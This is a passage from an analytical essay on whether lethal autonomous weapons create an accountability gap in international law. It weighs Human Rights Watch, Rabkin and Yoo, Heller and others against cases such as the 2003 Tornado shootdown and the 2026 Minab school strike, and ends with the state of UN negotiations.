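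The objection is stronger on blame than on deterrence. A government that had to pay heavily for every wrongful death would have a reason to buy more accurate robots, but it would not have to admit that anyone had done wrong. When Human Rights Watch (2015) announced *Mind the Gap*, its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, said that calling such killings an "accident" or a "glitch" would trivialise them.

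Human Rights Watch also rejects allowing the weapons only where there are no civilians, because it doubts that armies would obey that limit. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in the desert, but even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas. The group therefore wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, so that the question of who is responsible never arises.

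*Mind the Gap* wisely presents the accountability gap as one of several arguments for a ban, since the gap alone would not be enough to justify one. States could close part of the gap by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently, an option the paper gives little attention.

### Changes since 2015

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), again written with the Harvard clinic, has one chapter on accountability. The chapter treats the gap as a violation of the right to a remedy and covers policing as well as war. It keeps the objections about knowledge, prevention and punishment but no longer argues separately that a robot commits no crime for which a commander could be held responsible. Human Rights Watch does not explain the omission. Without that argument, the case against command responsibility depends much more on how predictable and controllable a particular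 weapon is.

The main addition is an argument about artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch argues that because operators cannot trace how a deep-learning system reaches a decision, they cannot predict or prevent harmful ones. That doesn't quite follow. A commander may know from tests that a robot mistakes brooms for rifles one time in fifty, and that may be enough warning even without knowing why it happens.

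The group now says that holding programmers and manufacturers liable would often be unfair, because they have limited control over what the weapon does in the field. It also sees a moral hazard, because operators might take more risks with autonomous weapons if they expected the manufacturer to take the blame.

Human Rights Watch has also changed its proposal. Its 2025 definition covers any system that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, including Phalanx and Iron Dome, which brings it much closer to the Pentagon's. Human Rights Watch no longer wants to ban everything within its definition. Its proposed treaty would prohibit systems that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest.

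Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) reported that a Pentagon memo from that January had apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If so, a prosecutor would lose a useful standard for judging whether an American commander had been reckless.

Three months later, Human Rights Watch applied the phrase "accountability gap" to military AI more widely in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations. The briefing deals mainly with decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a person decides whether to attack, and leaves autonomous weapons aside. It attributes the gap to opaque software and to contracts that governments keep secret, and asks for a moratorium on basing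 targeting decisions on AI. This problem differs from the one in *Mind the Gap* because somebody approved the strike, and a court could in principle try that person. The briefing cites reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each name proposed by a system called Lavender. If officers review targets that quickly, a prosecutor might have trouble proving that the officer who approved a strike knew the target was a civilian.

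## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

### Weapon or subordinate

Rabkin and Yoo compare an autonomous weapon to a soldier under command, and Human Rights Watch bases most of its case against command responsibility on the same comparison. The group objects that a robot cannot commit a crime, but this objection no longer applies if the law treats the machine as a weapon, like a rifle. A court would then judge the commander's own decision to launch it, not whether the machine committed a crime.

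Heller (2023), a law professor in Copenhagen who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, makes the fullest argument that critics overstate the accountability gap. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he treats the machine as a weapon. He argues that operators and programmers are directly responsible if they use it to commit a war crime on purpose, or activate it knowing that a war crime is virtually certain. Where the law punishes recklessness, knowing that a war crime could result is enough. Command responsibility still applies, but only between commanders and their human subordinates.

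Heller reports that nearly every scholar on either side accepts that a commander cannot bear command responsibility for a machine. This undercuts the part of Rabkin and Yoo's answer that relies on command responsibility, but not their simpler point that somebody has to order the weapon into action. Human Rights Watch's broadest objection also matters less, since it rules out a legal theory that a prosecutor could often do without, though the prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew.

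Critics also worry that so many people build, approve and launch an autonomous weapon that each could blame the others. Heller replies that deliberate misuse would probably leave a trace in the machine's records, and that the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew of the danger. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated it did not know that it confused the two, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

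Calling the programmer an accomplice seems hasty, because nobody in this example has committed a crime that the programmer could have assisted. A prosecutor might instead accuse the programmer of committing the crime through the officer, but knowing that software has a flaw is very different from intending policemen to die.

Heller's argument about superiors is stronger. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a prosecutor need not identify the soldiers who committed a crime, as long as they belonged to a group under the superior's control. By the same reasoning, the managers of a software company might be responsible for a crime by one of their programmers even if nobody could identify which one.

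Heller concedes that when a weapon errs in a way nobody expected, nobody is criminally responsible. But he argues that the same is true of soldiers' errors. A soldier who destroys an ambulance in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has committed no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. A soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot has not committed one either if dozens of civilians arrive while the missile is in the air. Heller therefore concludes that the lack of accountability is an argument against autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than people do.

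### What a commander can foresee

Rabkin and Yoo would hold commanders responsible for what their robots foreseeably do. How that standard applies depends heavily on what exactly the commander must foresee. Suppose tests find that an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter in 2% of its attacks, and a commander uses it for 100 attacks. If the errors are independent, the expected number is two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Yet before any single attack, there is a 98% chance that the weapon has the right target, and the commander cannot tell which attacks will go wrong. Suppose also that human crews would err in 5% of the same attacks, or about five times.

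Rabkin and Yoo would choose the weapon because it makes three fewer errors. But their test of responsibility does not specify whether the commander must foresee the particular error or only that some errors will happen. Both readings give awkward results, since the first leaves nobody responsible for the weapon's two wrongful killings, and the second makes the commander responsible for both after choosing the safer method.

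Human Rights Watch would point out that no court could convict anyone for the deaths of two civilians. Heller would answer that no court could convict the crews for honest mistakes either.

His comparison is less simple once it includes soldiers who kill civilians on purpose. Suppose one of the crews' five wrongful attacks was deliberate, the other four were mistakes, and each attack killed one person. The crews would cause four deaths for which nobody could stand trial, and the weapon would cause two, so the weapon would kill fewer people and leave fewer deaths unpunished. If the weapon's error rate were between 4% and 5%, it would still kill fewer civilians than the crews, but more of the deaths would go unpunished. People would have to choose between saving lives and having someone to put on trial only in that range, and nobody knows whether real weapons would fall within it.

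A commander who knew the 2% error rate would not normally meet the Rome Statute's test for intent or knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, and an 87% chance of an error somewhere in the campaign falls short of that. Over 500 attacks the chance would pass 99.99%, but a court would hardly convict the commander for that reason alone, since almost anyone who plans a long air campaign can be sure that some attack will go wrong. The law of war mostly judges attacks one at a time, and the commander expected each one to hit a fighter.

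A prosecutor would have a better chance arguing recklessness, in a court that accepts it. When the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, it interpreted "wilfully" attacking civilians to include recklessness. Heller briefly describes recklessness as knowing that a crime could result, and under that description even a 2% risk might be enough. But recklessness usually means taking an unjustified risk, and the commander's choice looks justified if the alternative is crews that err more than twice as often.

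A commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon looks less justified if there was a safer way to use it. If having a person check each target would have cut the error rate to half a percent, and there was time to check, a commander who didn't do so might well be reckless. Negligence alone would not be enough to convict the commander, because article 28 of the Rome Statute punishes it only when subordinates have committed a crime.

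An average error rate can also hide where the errors happen. The weapon might err in 40% of attacks near farms, where it mistakes tools for rifles, and almost never anywhere else. If one attack in twenty happens near a farm, the overall rate is still about 2%. A commander who knows this pattern and sends the weapon to a farming village can foresee a wrongful killing far more specifically than one who knows only the overall rate. Tests that find such patterns would therefore make it easier to hold someone responsible, provided the results reach the commander.

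Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that unpredictability counts against the commander, because the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons and so bars them from using a system they cannot reliably understand in the conditions at hand. Human Rights Watch draws the opposite conclusion, that the commander escapes responsibility because the weapon was unpredictable. Filler's argument works against an officer who knows that nobody has tested the weapon properly, but not against one who relied on sound-looking tests that turned out to be wrong.

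Filler also calls any accountability gap an institutional choice. His model is the US Navy, which can remove a captain from command after a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep. Armies could treat commanders of autonomous weapons the same way, without proving a crime. But losing a command is a much lighter penalty than prison, and the commander's superiors make the decision.

### Whether state responsibility is enough

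A government whose citizens died can avoid most of these problems by making a claim against the state that used the weapon. International law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as acts of the state, even when soldiers exceed their orders. This applies whether the fatal error came from a general, a lieutenant or software that they activated. In 2022 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that a state is responsible for all its wrongful acts, including those involving such weapons. The state must then make full reparation, by restoring what it took, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong.

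The claimant does not have to find a guilty individual but must still show that the state broke a rule. That may be impossible if a weapon kills a farmer even though the army took every feasible precaution. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the ban on attacking civilians when it hits one through an honest and reasonable mistake, and if it does not, the state owes nothing.

In *War Torts*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed strict liability for serious violations of the law of war. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she went further and argued that states should pay for civilian harm even when they break no rule. In the invented example, the state would then pay for two deaths if it used the weapon and five if it used crews, which would give it a reason to choose the safer method.

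Enforcement is the main weakness. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and victims cannot bring one themselves. In 1986 the court found that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua and owed reparation. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the proceedings, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid. Governments also sometimes pay without accepting blame, as the United States did in 1996 when it settled Iran's case over flight 655.

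Human Rights Watch is right that state responsibility puts no blame on individuals, but in practice prosecuting them has a similar weakness to claims against states. A government that refuses to pay for a wrongful attack is unlikely to put its own officers on trial for it.

### The Tornado and the school in Minab

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

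A British board of inquiry found several contributing causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew had trained for generic threats and lacked communications that would have given them more information. The board recommended improvements, and no one is publicly known to have been prosecuted.

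Rabkin and Yoo count the Patriot as an autonomous weapon, but in this case soldiers decided to fire. The shooting was also unlikely to have been a war crime, because the rules that protect civilians do not cover allied airmen. The case is still a useful test of foreseeability. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that training exercises had already shown that systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. Rabkin and Yoo's answer does not allow for cases where an army has ample warning of a danger but no one person knows enough to be guilty of a crime.

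A far deadlier mistake occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that an unreleased Pentagon review had found flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on artificial intelligence. The software involved was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

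An independent investigation into the Iran school strike began in March and included interviews with service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). As with the Tornado, nobody is publicly known to have been charged.

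If the officers honestly mistook the school for a military target, they are in much the same position as Heller's soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a tank. Minab therefore supports Heller's claim that the gap is not unique to autonomous weapons. It offers less support to Rabkin and Yoo, who rely on there being a human decision for a court to judge, because there has been no public accounting in this case, let alone a trial.

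State responsibility fits Minab better. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the reports about old images are right, Iran could argue that the United States broke this duty, and would not need to prove any officer's guilt. But Iran would struggle to find a court, because in 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty Iran had used to bring several earlier cases against it at the International Court of Justice.

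### What governments say now

American policy puts responsibility on people. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, the rules on attacks bind persons rather than weapons, which is close to Heller's view. The 2023 version of the directive on autonomy keeps the duty of appropriate care. But it is uncertain how much of the directive will last, because of the January 2026 memo that Human Rights Watch criticised and the update the president ordered in June.

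Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia are among the states that say existing law is sufficient, while others want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

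The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) had a section on accountability, centered on the sentence that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft would require states to ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and to have effective means of investigating possible violations. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the sentence about machines but insisted that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

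The draft adopts the view that the machine is a weapon, but it makes individuals responsible for their decisions "in accordance with applicable international law". This leaves the mental element unchanged, so a commander who could not be convicted under existing law could not be convicted under the draft either.

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and it too includes measures on responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised late changes by states including Russia and the United States. These changes removed references to design and development, which might have helped extend responsibility to programmers, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing the reference to traceability weakens Heller's argument a little, because he expects the machine's records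 to expose deliberate misuse, and an army may not keep good records unless it has to. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that it understood the text to create no new legal obligations.

The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this could cover a loose network of sensors and software. Because the description depends on what the system can do, a targeting network might qualify even if a person approved a particular strike. The software used for Minab would presumably not qualify unless it and the missiles together could have carried out the attack without a person.

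By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch, but the convention's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the majority kept weakening its proposal through the last night to win over the two countries. Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Because the decision requires consensus, Russia or the United States can still block any binding rule on who is responsible for these weapons.
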